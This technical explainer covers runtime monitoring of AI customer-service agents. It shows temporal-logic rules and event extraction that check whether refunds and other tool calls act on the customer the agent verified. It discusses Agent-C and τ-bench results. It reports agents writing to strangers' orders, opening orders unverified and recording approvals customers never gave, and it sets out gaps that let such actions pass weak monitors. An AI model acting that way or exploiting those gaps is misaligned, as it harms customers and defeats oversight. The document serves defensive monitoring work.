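# Parametric runtime monitoring: checking that an AI agent's tool calls act on the customer it verified

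## How an agent can verify one customer and act on another

Parametric runtime monitoring checks a program's actions, either as it runs or from its logs afterwards, against rules that contain variables. For example, an ordinary rule might require a login before a payment, while a parametric rule also requires that both involve the same account, whichever account that is. Software engineers developed the technique for conventional programs, but it can also detect when an AI customer service agent verifies one customer's identity and then changes another customer's account.

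### Tool calls, writes and traces

An agent of this kind is a language model that can either write to the customer or call a tool. A tool is a function in the company's software, such as one that looks up an order. To call it, the model writes the function's name and its arguments, which are the values the function needs. The software around the model runs the function and returns the result as text, and the model continues.

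*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi et al., 2025) includes a conversation that shows how an agent identifies a customer and then acts on her order. A simulated shopper wants to return a water bottle and gives the name Mei Davis and the zip code 80217. The agent calls `find_user_id_by_name_zip` with the first name, last name and zip code, and gets the customer identifier `mei_davis_8935`. It uses that identifier to fetch her profile, which lists two order numbers. It then uses one of those numbers to fetch the order, which includes what she bought, how she paid, whether the parcel arrived, and the identifier of the customer who placed it. Once she agrees, the agent calls `return_delivered_order_items`, and the shop's database records the return.

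Only that last call is a write, meaning a tool call that changes a record, such as a refund, cancellation or address change. A mistaken write can move somebody's money or parcel. The earlier calls only read records, though a mistaken read can still leak private data.

The conversation comes from a benchmark called *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025). Its return function takes an order number, a list of items and a payment method, but no customer identifier. Although the order record contains its owner's identifier, nothing in the call shows whose identity the agent confirmed earlier.

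A trace is the ordered record of an agent's tool calls, their results and the user's messages. A monitor is a program that checks a trace against a rule. It rarely needs the whole trace, so it reads a simplified version made of events, each with a name and some data values. The successful lookup above becomes the event verified(mei_davis_8935). *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, points out that the choice of events limits which rules can be stated. If a refund event records only that a refund happened, no rule can check whose order was refunded.

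### The duty, and an example that breaks it

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, supplies the duty that the monitor has to check. In this benchmark one language model plays the customer and another has to serve that customer under a written company policy. The retail shop that Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, describe has 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and its agent has six tools that read and seven that write. As a measure of ability the benchmark is now of little use, since AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a Stanford database of test results, marks it as saturated. Its policy is still a clear statement of what the agent owes the customer.

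At the start of the conversation, the agent must look up the customer's identifier by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer provides the identifier. It may then help that customer with any number of requests, but it "must deny any requests for tasks related to any other user". Before each write, it must also list the details and get an explicit yes.

The policy uses the word "authenticate" for the lookup, but a name and a zip code are not secrets. An event verified(C1) therefore means that the lookup returned C1's account and does not establish that C1 is the person typing.

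The tools' code enforces some of the shop's restrictions. For example, Yao and colleagues note that a tool returns an error if the payment method is missing from the customer's profile. Other restrictions exist only in the policy text, and the agent has to remember them. The return function has no record of the verified customer to compare with the order's owner, so the agent itself must make sure it serves only that customer.

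Suppose that customer C1 owns order O7 and customer C2 owns order O9. C1 opens a chat and gives an email address, and the lookup returns C1. C1 asks for a refund on O7 and gets it, then pastes in a second order number, O9. This could be a slip, a partner's order or an attempted theft, and the tool call looks the same in each case. The agent refunds O9 too. With "refund" standing for any write, the trace is:

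verified(C1), refund(O7), refund(O9)

Two rules that sound alike in English give different results here. The order-only rule requires every refund(o) to come after some event verified(c), where c may be any customer. The entity-bound rule also requires that c owns o.

| Event | Order-only rule | Entity-bound rule |
|---|---|---|
| verified(C1) | nothing to check yet | nothing to check yet |
| refund(O7) | accepts: a verification came first | accepts: O7 belongs to C1, and the agent verified C1 |
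| refund(O9) | accepts: a verification came first | rejects: O9 belongs to C2, and the agent never verified C2 |

The only difference is the condition "and c owns o". To check it, the monitor needs an ownership relation, which is a trusted mapping from each record to the customer or customers it belongs to. The monitor can't rely on the agent's statement about who owns O9, because the agent is what the monitor is checking.

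Researchers have already written entity-bound rules for this kind of shop. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let the agent open an order only after a lookup by email has succeeded, and only if the order exists and belongs to the customer the lookup returned. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built an ownership check into a program that vets tool calls. In their tests on τ²-bench, the check stopped 268 calls on resources the customer did not own.

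The entity-bound rule does not cover the whole policy. In the trace verified(C1), verified(C2), refund(O9), the agent verified both customers before it acted, so the rule accepts the refund. The retail policy still forbids it because the agent may help only one customer per conversation. Catching this violation requires a separate rule that forbids verifying two different customers in the same conversation.

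### Rules, monitors and verdicts

Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that checks whether a single run of a system obeys a stated rule. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict of true, false or inconclusive. They say a good monitor should return "inconclusive" while some continuation of the run could still change the answer, and return "true" or "false" as soon as no continuation could.

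One of their examples has the same form as "no write before verification". A program must do nothing bad until it has called its initialisation function. If it does something bad first, it has broken the rule, and no later event can change that. A finite trace that violates a rule however it continues is called a bad prefix. Some rules have no bad prefixes. "Every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets an answer" has none, because an answer may still come however long the customer has waited.

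In the earlier example, once the program has called the initialisation function with no bad event before it, the rule is true whatever happens next. This explains formally why the order-only rule fails. In the running example, the order-only rule reaches its final verdict, true, at the first event, verified(C1). The monitor could then switch itself off, even though the agent could still act on any order in the shop. Under the entity-bound rule, the verdict stays inconclusive through the first two events and turns false at refund(O9). Verifying C2 afterwards does not change the verdict.

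A monitor can work online, taking in each event as the run produces it, or offline, on recorded runs. Offline checking puts no load on the live system and covers whole conversations, but its main weakness, as Bartocci and colleagues note, is that it finds a violation only after the run has ended. By then, the money from refund(O9) may be gone. An online monitor is also too late if it receives the refund event only after the refund has completed. Leucker and Schallhart treat detection as the core of the field and intervention as something built on top of it. Preventing the refund requires a gate, which is a monitor that can refuse a call before it runs.

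Proving in advance that the agent will never make this mistake would require a precise description of the system, and nobody has a description of a large language model that predicts which order number it will write next. Both model checking, which examines every execution that a model of the system allows, and theorem proving, which establishes a program's correctness by mathematical proof, need such a description. Runtime verification can treat the system as a black box because it checks only whether the observed trace obeys the rule. A clean verdict therefore applies only to that run and doesn't guarantee that later conversations will obey the rule.

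Proof is still useful for the monitor, which is a far smaller program than the agent. Sankar and colleagues wrote their monitor in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and proved that its decisions match the formal meaning of the policy. The guarantee holds if the monitor reads the true state of the records, every consequential call passes through it, and people have written the right policy.

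Another option is to give the policy and the transcript to a second language model and ask it to judge whether the agent complied. This can cover duties such as the retail policy's ban on subjective recommendations, which seems hard to express as a rule over events. For the identity duty, though, a lookup in the ownership relation is much better than a model's opinion. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a language model to judge the agent's output, on a case in which a shopper named Sofia Li asks to return a camera. The agent opened her order without any verification and disclosed its details. The two rules above cover only writes, so they do not apply to opening an order, which is a read. But even an order-only rule would have caught the mistake if it were extended to reads.

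Sankar and colleagues used both methods and kept the results separate. Replaying a recorded conversation against the formal policy shows exactly whether a call broke it. They call the rates from their language-model judge approximate, partly because the judge could miss evidence that the monitor checks, and partly because the same model produced some of the conversations it graded.

A third option is to compare the records at the end of a conversation with what they should be, which is how τ-bench scores agents. This would catch the refund on O9, because that order should not have changed. It would miss an agent that skipped verification but happened to refund the right order. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, since an agent can issue a return without the customer's explicit consent and still get a full score. The comparison also can't be made in a live service, where the correct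 final records aren't known in advance.

### Three faults that look alike

A customer who finds a stranger's refund on their account cannot tell what went wrong in the conversation. At least three faults could have caused it, and some are easier to detect from the trace than others.

In the running example, the agent verified the right person and then wrote to a record of someone it had not verified. A monitor can detect this fault because the trace contains the verified customer and the order number, and the ownership relation links orders to customers. If the agent fetched O9 before refunding it, the trace also contains the owner's identifier. Otherwise, the three events alone are not enough, and the monitor has to look up the owner in the company's records.

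Mishra and colleagues read failed conversations by hand and found agents that carried out a request on the wrong order. If C1 owns both orders, the entity-bound rule does not catch this mistake, because it checks whose record the agent changed and not whether the customer wanted the change.

The lookup can also pick out the wrong person. Suppose C1 and C2 share a name and a zip code. C1 asks for a refund on "my last order", the lookup returns C2, and the agent refunds C2's last order. The trace is verified(C2), refund(O9), and both rules accept it. C2 would have produced the same trace by asking for the refund, so a monitor that reads only these events cannot distinguish the two cases. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) proves a related limit for agents: if lookups return the same results whether one record matches or two, an agent is equally likely in both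 situations to act before it asks a question. In the paper's conversations with earlier models, a lookup that returned the namesake first led to wrong-account writes about a quarter of the time. The remedy has to come from the lookup or from a question to the customer, because no rule over verified and refund events can recover information that the lookup never returned.

In the remaining fault, verification has failed or lapsed, and the agent carries on as if it were valid. How much of this a monitor can detect depends on how tool calls are turned into events. Suppose the lookup returns "Error: user not found" and the agent refunds O7 anyway. If every call to the lookup tool produces a verified event, the trace omits the failure and the agent appears to comply. If only a result that names a customer produces one, the trace has no verified event, and the refund breaks both the order-only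 rule and the entity-bound one. Kamath and colleagues guard against this by requiring in the rule itself that the lookup succeed.

A lapsed verification is harder to detect. Suppose the agent verifies C1, who then walks away from a shared computer, and forty minutes later somebody else types into the same chat. The events are still in the right order, but their order doesn't show how much time has passed. The monitor needs timestamps, or an explicit event that marks the end of the session, and a rule for how long a verification lasts. The τ²-bench retail policy sets no such limit. Sankar and colleagues' system can restrict a condition to a time window, and it classes expired approvals, revoked approvals and approvals the customer never gave as authorisation failures.

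## Writing the rule with the customer as a variable

Before a monitor can check the retail policy, someone has to write the duty as a formula over events, and small differences in the formula change which refunds go through. The formulas below use metric first-order temporal logic. It is "first-order" because a formula can contain variables for customers and orders, "temporal" because it can refer to earlier events, and "metric" because it can specify how much earlier. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a program that checks logs against such formulas, and the notation here is close to the paper's.

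### From any verification to the owner's verification

Most of the work falls to an operator called ONCE. ONCE A is true at an event if A holds at that event or held at any earlier one. *Reelay* (2026), which describes a monitoring framework with the same operator, likewise counts the present moment as part of the past. With ONCE, the order-only rule becomes:

```
FORALL r. write(r) IMPLIES (ONCE EXISTS c. verified(c))
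```

In words, for every record r, if the current event writes to r, then the agent has verified some customer c. The monitor checks the formula at every event. It treats refund(O7) as write(O7).

A formula can contain a variable and still constrain only the order of events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) requires an earlier approved(a) for every destructive(a). In the generic version that Kekatos and colleagues ran on recorded attacks, a is the number of the recorded run, not the object acted on. Run 395 contains a database search, a read, a confirmation for a deletion and the deletion itself, but the monitor receives only approval(395) and destructive(395). It would also accept an approval to delete one file followed by the deletion of another. Kekatos and colleagues say that better precision requires binding the approval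 to the specific object.

For the shop, the obvious way to do this is to add the owner to the condition:

```
FORALL c, r. (write(r) AND owns(c, r)) IMPLIES (ONCE verified(c))
```

This every-owner rule correctly rejects refund(O9) in the running example.

Suppose order O4 has no recorded owner, perhaps because a guest placed it or the ownership table is out of date. No customer c satisfies owns(c, O4), so the part before IMPLIES is never true, and the rule lets the agent refund O4 for anybody. The agent could even skip the lookup, which the order-only rule would have caught.

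The every-owner rule can also be too strict. If C1 and C3 jointly own order O5, the rule applies to both, so C1 cannot get a refund until the agent has verified C3 as well.

Moving the owner from the condition into the requirement repairs both problems:

```
FORALL r. write(r) IMPLIES (EXISTS c. owns(c, r) AND (ONCE verified(c)))
```

The rule now allows a write only if the agent has verified at least one customer who owns the record. This some-owner rule is the full version of the entity-bound rule from the running example.

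| Trace | Every-owner rule | Some-owner rule |
|---|---|---|
| verified(C1), refund(O7) | accepts | accepts |
| verified(C1), refund(O9) | rejects: C2 not verified | rejects: C2 not verified |
| verified(C1), refund(O5), owned by C1 and C3 | rejects: C3 not verified | accepts: C1 is an owner |
| verified(C1), refund(O4), no recorded owner | accepts | rejects: no owner to verify |
| refund(O4) alone | accepts | rejects |

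Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu face a similar problem with a rule that a manager must approve each published report within six days. Their working version puts "some manager" inside the requirement, because an unapproved report is a violation by itself and no particular manager is responsible for it. In the shop, each violation is likewise tied to a record. MonPoly searches for violations, so a rule writer would give it the negated rule, which matches a write to r with no verified owner. MonPoly would then report the value of r.

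The every-owner form suits some other duties. *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (Basin, Hublet and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a rule adapted from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: if somebody uses data d, and d is personal data about user u, then u must have consented. Data about nobody needs no consent, and it seems right that data about two people needs consent from both. But an order without an owner probably means the records are incomplete, which is no reason to let everyone refund it.

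The position of owns(c, r) also determines when the monitor checks ownership. In the some-owner rule, owns(c, r) is outside ONCE, so the monitor uses the owner at the time of the write. If the rule instead used ONCE (verified(c) AND owns(c, r)), the monitor would use the owner at the time of the lookup, which could be wrong if the order's owner changed before the write.

ONCE covers the present time point as well as earlier ones, and MonPoly treats events at the same time point as unordered. If a log records a lookup and a refund at the same time point, it therefore satisfies the rule even if the refund ran first. Giving each event its own time point avoids this problem.

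### Variants for a real policy

**One customer per conversation.** The separate rule against verifying two different customers is:

```
FORALL c, d. (verified(c) AND (ONCE verified(d))) IMPLIES c = d
```

The trace verified(C1), verified(C2), refund(O9), which the some-owner rule accepts, breaks this rule at verified(C2), before any refund.

Both rules assume that each conversation has its own trace. In a log that mixes conversations, ONCE reaches back into all of them. If C2 passed a lookup yesterday, C1 could then get a refund on C2's order today. Adding a conversation identifier k to the events prevents this:

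```
FORALL k, r. write(k, r) IMPLIES (EXISTS c. owns(c, r) AND (ONCE verified(k, c)))
```

The trace verified(K1, C2), verified(K2, C1), refund(K2, O9) now breaks the rule, because the agent verified C2 only in conversation K1. The remaining formulas omit k and apply to traces that each cover one conversation.

**A verification that lapses when the caller changes.** ONCE never expires, so this rule needs the operator SINCE, which Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008), in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, define exactly. A SINCE B is true at an event if B held at that event or an earlier one, and A has held at every event after that, up to and including the present. ONCE B is shorthand for TRUE SINCE B. The rule becomes:

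```
FORALL r. write(r) IMPLIES
  (EXISTS c. owns(c, r) AND ((NOT caller_changed) SINCE verified(c)))
```

Suppose C1 also owns order O8. In the trace verified(C1), refund(O7), caller_changed, refund(O8), the rule accepts the refund on O7 and rejects the one on O8. It would accept the refund on O8 if another verified(C1) came between caller_changed and that refund. The GDPR rule mentioned above has the same form because it requires that the user has not revoked consent since giving it. The formula is only as reliable as the signal used for caller_changed, which might be a transferred phone call or a new login.

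**A time limit.** An interval after an operator restricts how far back the earlier event may lie:

```
FORALL r. write(r) IMPLIES (EXISTS c. owns(c, r) AND (ONCE[0,15m] verified(c)))
```

If the agent verifies C1 at minute 0, the rule accepts refund(O7) at minute 10 and rejects refund(O8) at minute 40. *Maris* (2025) describes a system for enforcing privacy policies on groups of cooperating agents. It includes a rule of this kind, which requires a particular database query within the hour before an agent sends outreach messages.

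A fixed limit interrupts customers who have been chatting the whole time. A limit on silence is an alternative, and it needs the operator PREVIOUS. As *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026) defines it, PREVIOUS refers only to the immediately preceding event, and its interval limits the time between the two. To allow at most ten minutes between consecutive events, the rule writer replaces the ONCE part with:

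```
(PREVIOUS[0,10m] TRUE) SINCE verified(c)
```

Suppose the agent verifies C1 at minute 0, C1 sends messages at minutes 8 and 16, and the agent refunds O8 at minute 20. The fifteen-minute limit rejects the refund, while the silence limit accepts it. If C1 instead walks away and somebody types forty minutes later, the gap exceeds the silence limit, and every write after that message needs a new lookup. The silence limit works only if the trace includes the user's messages as events.

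**An authorised representative.** C2 may have allowed C1 to manage C2's orders. The rule then needs a variable p for the person whom the agent verified, who may differ from the owner c:

```
FORALL r. write(r) IMPLIES
  (EXISTS c, p. owns(c, r) AND (ONCE verified(p)) AND
    (p = c OR ((NOT revoked(c, p)) SINCE authorised(c, p))))
```

The rule accepts the sequence authorised(C2, C1), verified(C1), refund(O9), but rejects the refund if revoked(C2, C1) comes before it. Customers usually set up such permissions long before the conversation, so the permissions have to come from the company's records.

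Authorisation events must not come from the agent. Basin, Hublet and colleagues note that a system told to ensure consent could logically comply by recording consent every time it uses somebody's data. They therefore let the enforcing program block a use of data but never create a consent event. By the same reasoning, an agent that accepts "my wife said it's fine" must not be able to produce authorised(C2, C1).

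**A verification that covers some accounts only.** A lookup by email may be enough for a refund but not for a change of bank details. Here verified has a second value, the method m, and a trusted relation covers(m, r) lists what each method unlocks:

```
FORALL r. write(r) IMPLIES
  (EXISTS c, m. owns(c, r) AND covers(m, r) AND (ONCE verified(c, m)))
```

Suppose customer C1 owns both order O7 and bank record B1, and verification by email permits writes only to O7. In the trace verified(C1, email), write(O7), write(B1), the rule accepts the write to O7 and rejects the write to B1. The owner and the method have to appear in the same verified event. If the formula checked them separately, an email lookup of C2 and a stronger check of C1 would together allow a write to C2's bank record.

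### How Agent-C checks a call while the model writes it

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, applies an entity-bound rule of this kind to a working agent. Its rule for get_order_details, the tool that opens an order, uses a template called `before`, which has four slots:

| Slot | Content in this rule |
|---|---|
| Restricted call | get_order_details, for any order |
| When the rule applies | always |
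| Required earlier call | a customer lookup by email |
| What must be true of the two calls | the lookup succeeded; the order's owner equals the customer it returned; the order exists |

The ownership check is in the last slot, as part of the requirement, so Agent-C refuses to open an order with no owner. If the check were in the second slot, as a condition for applying the rule, the missing-owner problem would return. `before` also requires the lookup to happen strictly earlier, which avoids the problem with simultaneous events.

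The rule has limits. The function that returns an order's owner returns a single customer, so a joint order would need a different function. Any earlier lookup satisfies the rule, so an agent that looks up C1 and then C2 may open the orders of both. Only lookups by email count, so the rule would reject calls for Mei Davis, who gave her name and zip code, even though the policy allows lookups by those details. In their rule for cancelling an order, Kamath and colleagues join two `before` templates with "or", one for each kind of lookup.

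Suppose the agent has looked up C1 and the model starts to write a call that opens O9. Agent-C lets the model finish the tool's name and arguments, then queries the shop's database for the facts the rule mentions and finds that C2 owns O9. It adds the proposed call to the trace, translates the trace and the rule into logical formulas, and passes them to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. The formulas can be satisfied only if an earlier lookup returned C2. The trace contains only a lookup that returned C1, so no solution exists, and Agent-C discards the call before it runs.

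The query checks whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy the rule. Requiring every continuation to do so would be too strict, because the agent could always break some rule later. If none can, the trace with the new call added is a bad prefix in the sense of runtime verification. For a rule about the past, such as this one, later events make no difference. The continuation matters for rules such as "close every file you open", where the agent may still make the required call.

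When Agent-C refuses a tool call, the model tries again. With open-weight models, whose internals the developer can access, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name and has the model generate a new call from there. Commercial providers don't expose enough of the model's word probabilities for that, so Agent-C sends the whole prompt again. If several attempts fail, Agent-C adds an error message to the conversation and the model continues.

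One of Kamath and colleagues' test cases closely resembles the running example. A simulated customer, Sophia Hernandez, gives her own email address and asks to return a laptop from an order that belongs to Ethan Thomas. She is told to insist that both accounts are hers. The researchers ran a small open model under AgentSpec, an earlier system that uses rules to restrict an agent's actions but cannot consult the shop's records. The agent verified Sophia correctly and then tried to fetch Ethan's order. Under Agent-C, the same model could not open the order and eventually passed her to a human.

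### Results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, 17 in retail and 17 in airline. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the written rules. Utility is the share of tasks in which it followed the rules and completed the task.

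Over all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised the conformance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 77.4% to 100% and that of GPT-5 from 83.7% to 100%. The results for the ordinary tasks, in percent, were:

| Model | Guard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |
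| GPT-5 | none | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |

The paper's headline result is that utility rises from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. These figures do not follow from the results in the table. Pooling the ordinary tasks gives a rise from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, which are gains of about the same size. Part of the gain may come from how utility is defined, since an agent that completes a task by breaking a rule scores zero.

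The adversarial tasks lower the unguarded conformance figures. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in only 4 of the 17 adversarial retail tasks, and in 5 it caused the harm the customer wanted. With Agent-C, no model caused any of the listed harms. Both commercial models date from 2025, so their unguarded scores are weak evidence about current models, but Agent-C's guarantee does not depend on which model writes the calls.

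The comparison with other guards is less complete, because Kamath and colleagues ran DynaGuard and AgentSpec only with the open Qwen3 models. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C with the largest of these models. Using that model, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 without a guard.

### What full conformance leaves open

Agent-C refuses every call that would break its rules, so its design should produce 100% conformance to those rules. Kamath and colleagues also prove this property, assuming that no other process changes the shop's records during the run. The score is good evidence that the software works but much weaker evidence that the rules are right, and some of the printed rules are looser than the policy.

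For example, a refund must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The printed condition accepts any payment identifier containing "gift_card", so a stranger's gift card would satisfy it. Only the tool's own check that the payment method is in the customer's profile prevents a refund to that card.

The policy also requires the customer's explicit yes before a write. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records the customer's approval, and the rule requires a call to that tool before the write. But the agent makes this call itself, so the trace still conforms if the agent records an approval that the customer never gave. Basin, Hublet and colleagues avoid this problem by never letting the enforcing program create consent.

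The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn the policy into Agent-C rules, and they print its rule for opening a customer's profile next to one written by a human. The human's rule requires that the profile belong to the customer the lookup returned. The model's rule requires a successful lookup but puts a wildcard in place of the profile's owner. Because it is an order-only rule, it allows the agent to open C2's profile after verifying C1.

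The model's version also contains six requirements joined by "or", one for each of six tools that write. Each requirement holds trivially if the agent never calls that tool, so the group fails only if the agent calls all six tools and breaks every requirement. As in the missing-owner problem, a condition that never becomes true makes its rule useless.

Kamath and colleagues call both versions correct. On the ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, the model's rules and the human's both scored 100% conformance and 42.1% utility. Those tasks probably give an agent little reason to open a stranger's profile, so they are a poor test of the difference. Even the adversarial set has only five tasks, three in retail and two in airline, in which the customer asks to change somebody else's order or reservation. A rule writer would learn more from a few short traces with known right answers, like those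 in the table of the two owner rules.

### Choices for the rule writer

Before the monitor goes live, its developers need to decide whether it allows writes to records with no owner. Refusing them is the safer default, because otherwise the agent could, without breaking the rule, change any record whose owner is missing from the ownership table. Refusing will also block some honest customers, such as people who checked out as guests, so a human should review refused writes.

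For joint records, verifying one owner is usually enough for a refund to the original card, since the money goes back where it came from. Verifying every owner makes more sense for writes that could hurt another owner, such as redirecting a payout. The rule for those writes should require both the every-owner and some-owner formulas to hold, because the every-owner formula alone accepts records that nobody owns.

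The one-customer rule can be strict or forgiving. As written above, it fires whenever two lookups return different people, including when C1 mistypes an email address, the lookup returns C2, and the agent then corrects the mistake. A more forgiving rule lets the agent write only to records of the customer it verified last:

```
FORALL r. write(r) IMPLIES (EXISTS c. owns(c, r) AND
  ((NOT EXISTS d. (verified(d) AND NOT d = c)) SINCE verified(c)))
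```

This rule accepts verified(C2), verified(C1), refund(O7) and would reject a refund on O9 at that point. But it also lets the agent serve C1 and then C2 in one conversation, which the retail policy forbids. That would help a thief who has a list of stolen email addresses. The strict rule fits the policy better, as long as a corrected typo leads to a review or a new conversation rather than an accusation.

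The right time limit depends on the channel. A limit on silence suits a chat window on a shared computer, where somebody else might sit down. On a phone line, a caller can hand over the phone without any pause, so a fixed limit or a new check before high-stakes writes is better.

The rule writer also has to decide whether the rule covers reads. Agent-C's rule for opening orders prevents the agent from disclosing a stranger's order and gives it less chance to go on to refund that order. The lookup tools the agent uses to verify customers have to stay exempt, or it could never verify anyone. Covering reads also blocks people with a legitimate interest in someone else's order, such as a gift recipient who wants to know when the gift will arrive. A shop that wants to help them can add a tool that returns only the delivery date.

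## Turning tool calls into events that name a customer

The formulas above refer to events such as verified(C1) and write(O9), but an agent's software records function names, arguments and results. A program called an extractor turns these records into events. If it puts the wrong customer into an event, even a correct rule gives the wrong verdict.

### The extraction procedure

The developer sets up the extractor in this order:

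1. Sort the tools into those that verify, those that read and those that write.
2. Decide which results count as a successful verification.
3. Take the customer's identifier from the tool's result, not from the model's arguments or messages.
4. Find the owner of each record in a trusted store.
5. Emit the event.

In the τ²-bench shop, `find_user_id_by_email` and `find_user_id_by_name_zip` verify customers. Six of the seven write tools change an order, and `modify_user_address` changes a customer's profile. The developer also notes which argument of each write tool identifies the record. For example, *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) includes the definition of `modify_pending_order_payment`, which requires an order number and a payment method. The order number identifies the record.

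A call to `get_user_details` returns a customer's profile but does not verify the customer, because the agent makes it with a customer identifier, which the policy does not accept on its own. If the extractor counted this call as verification, anyone who had seen C2's identifier could pass as C2, and the monitor would miss the violation.

Agent-C's rule for opening an order treats a lookup as successful unless its output is exactly "Error: user not found", so a timeout message would pass. This is harmless in Agent-C because the rule also requires the output to match the order's owner, which a timeout message would not. A safer extractor emits verified(c) only if c identifies an existing customer and the result came from a lookup that the agent made.

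Comparing the result of a customer lookup with an order's owner can also produce a false match if both values are error texts. The function that Kamath and colleagues use to find an order's owner returns "Error: Order not found" if the order does not exist. If a failed customer lookup returned the same text, it would match every missing order. Agent-C's rule prevents this by checking separately that the lookup succeeded and that the order exists.

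Tools also differ in how they treat closed accounts. According to Slack's *users.lookupByEmail method*, looking up a deactivated user returns an error. Okta's *Read User* states that its connector to the help-desk software Zendesk can still read deleted users. With a tool like that, the extractor must also check the account's status.

Some verifications cover less than a whole account. Shipped Suite's *How does AI verifies customer identity*, a help page for an AI support agent, describes user authentication, which uses an email address or phone number and gives access to the customer's order history and account details, and order authentication, which gives access to one order only. If the extractor emitted verified(C1) for both, somebody who had authenticated only for order O7 could get a refund on C1's other order, O8, and the monitor would miss it. Google Cloud's retail component has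 several levels of verification. The first requires a match on the caller's phone number, and higher levels require more information. The event should record the method or level, as verified(c, m) does above, and for order authentication it should also record the order.

The extractor has to take the customer's identifier from the tool's result because the model wrote the arguments and may have copied them from something the customer typed. Workato's *Establish user identity*, a guide to building workplace agents, lists claims that an agent cannot verify from a conversation, such as being an administrator or having a colleague's permission. It advises developers to use the authenticated email address to fetch the person's role from the identity system. Reading the result is not enough if the tool copies the identifier from its arguments, because the extractor then gets the value the model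 wrote.

The extractor also depends on the field names in a result. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which an AI system builds a customer service agent, includes a log where the shop's service returned `orderStatus` instead of the documented `status`. The AI system added code to handle both names. If a lookup returned its customer field under an undocumented name, the extractor would find no customer and the monitor would reject legitimate refunds.

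### Finding the owner

Many write calls don't identify the owner. Goody, a gifting service, publishes an example of a call that cancels an order. The call takes a workspace identifier and an order identifier, and returns only the order identifier and the new status. For such calls, the extractor has to look up the owner in a store that the agent cannot change.

Agent-C queries the shop's database through small read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. One of them, `get_order_belongs_to`, takes an order number and returns the customer's identifier. In the event for a tool call, Agent-C stores the tool's name, arguments and output, along with the answers these functions returned just before the call.

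Recording the owner at that moment also helps anyone who checks the conversation later. Suppose O9 belonged to C2 when the agent refunded it for C1, and the shop moved the order to C1's account a week later. An extractor that used the current ownership table would miss the violation. If O9 had instead belonged to C1 at the time of the refund and moved to C2 later, the same extractor would cause a false alarm. Logs without recorded owners therefore need an ownership table with dates.

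Once the extractor has the owner, it emits write(r) together with owns(c, r) for each owner c. In recorded conversations, it can skip writes that returned an error, since those changed nothing. A gate has to emit the event before the call runs, so it can't skip writes that will fail.

### The running example in JSON

The calls below use a simplified version of the JSON format in Shopify's documentation for its order tool. Each result has the same `id` as its call.

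```json
{"id": 1, "method": "tools/call", "params": {
  "name": "find_user_id_by_email",
  "arguments": {"email": "c1@example.com"}}}
{"id": 1, "result": "C1"}

{"id": 2, "method": "tools/call", "params": {
  "name": "return_delivered_order_items",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "O7", "item_ids": ["I1"],
                "payment_method_id": "card_1"}}}
{"id": 2, "result": {"order_id": "O7", "status": "return requested"}}

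{"id": 3, "method": "tools/call", "params": {
  "name": "return_delivered_order_items",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "O9", "item_ids": ["I4"],
                "payment_method_id": "card_2"}}}
{"id": 3, "result": {"order_id": "O9", "status": "return requested"}}
```

| Call | What the extractor finds | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a verification tool, with an existing customer as its result | verified(C1) |
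| 2 | a write to O7, which the store lists under C1 | write(O7), owns(C1, O7) |
| 3 | a write to O9, which the store lists under C2 | write(O9), owns(C2, O9) |

The some-owner rule accepts call 2 and rejects call 3. The two calls differ only in their order, item and payment identifiers, so the rejection depends entirely on the ownership lookup. If an extractor filled in the missing owner with the customer the agent had just verified, it would emit owns(C1, O9), and the rule would accept every refund.

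### One customer with several identifiers

The same person may appear as c1@example.com in the lookup, C1 in the shop's database, a phone number in the call log and an account number in the billing system. A monitor that compares strings would treat these as four different people. If the extractor had emitted verified(c1@example.com) in the example, the monitor would have rejected C1's refund on C1's own order.

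The remedy is to choose one canonical identifier for each customer and convert all the others to it before emitting any event. The company should never change or reuse this identifier, which rules out email addresses and phone numbers. A single phone number can also take several forms. Sent's *Get contact by phone number for authenticated customer*, which documents a messaging service, shows one contact's number in its original form and three standard formats, alongside a unique identifier, which is the better choice. Shopify's order identifiers include the type of record, as in `gid://shopify/Order/789`, which distinguishes order 789 from customer 789.

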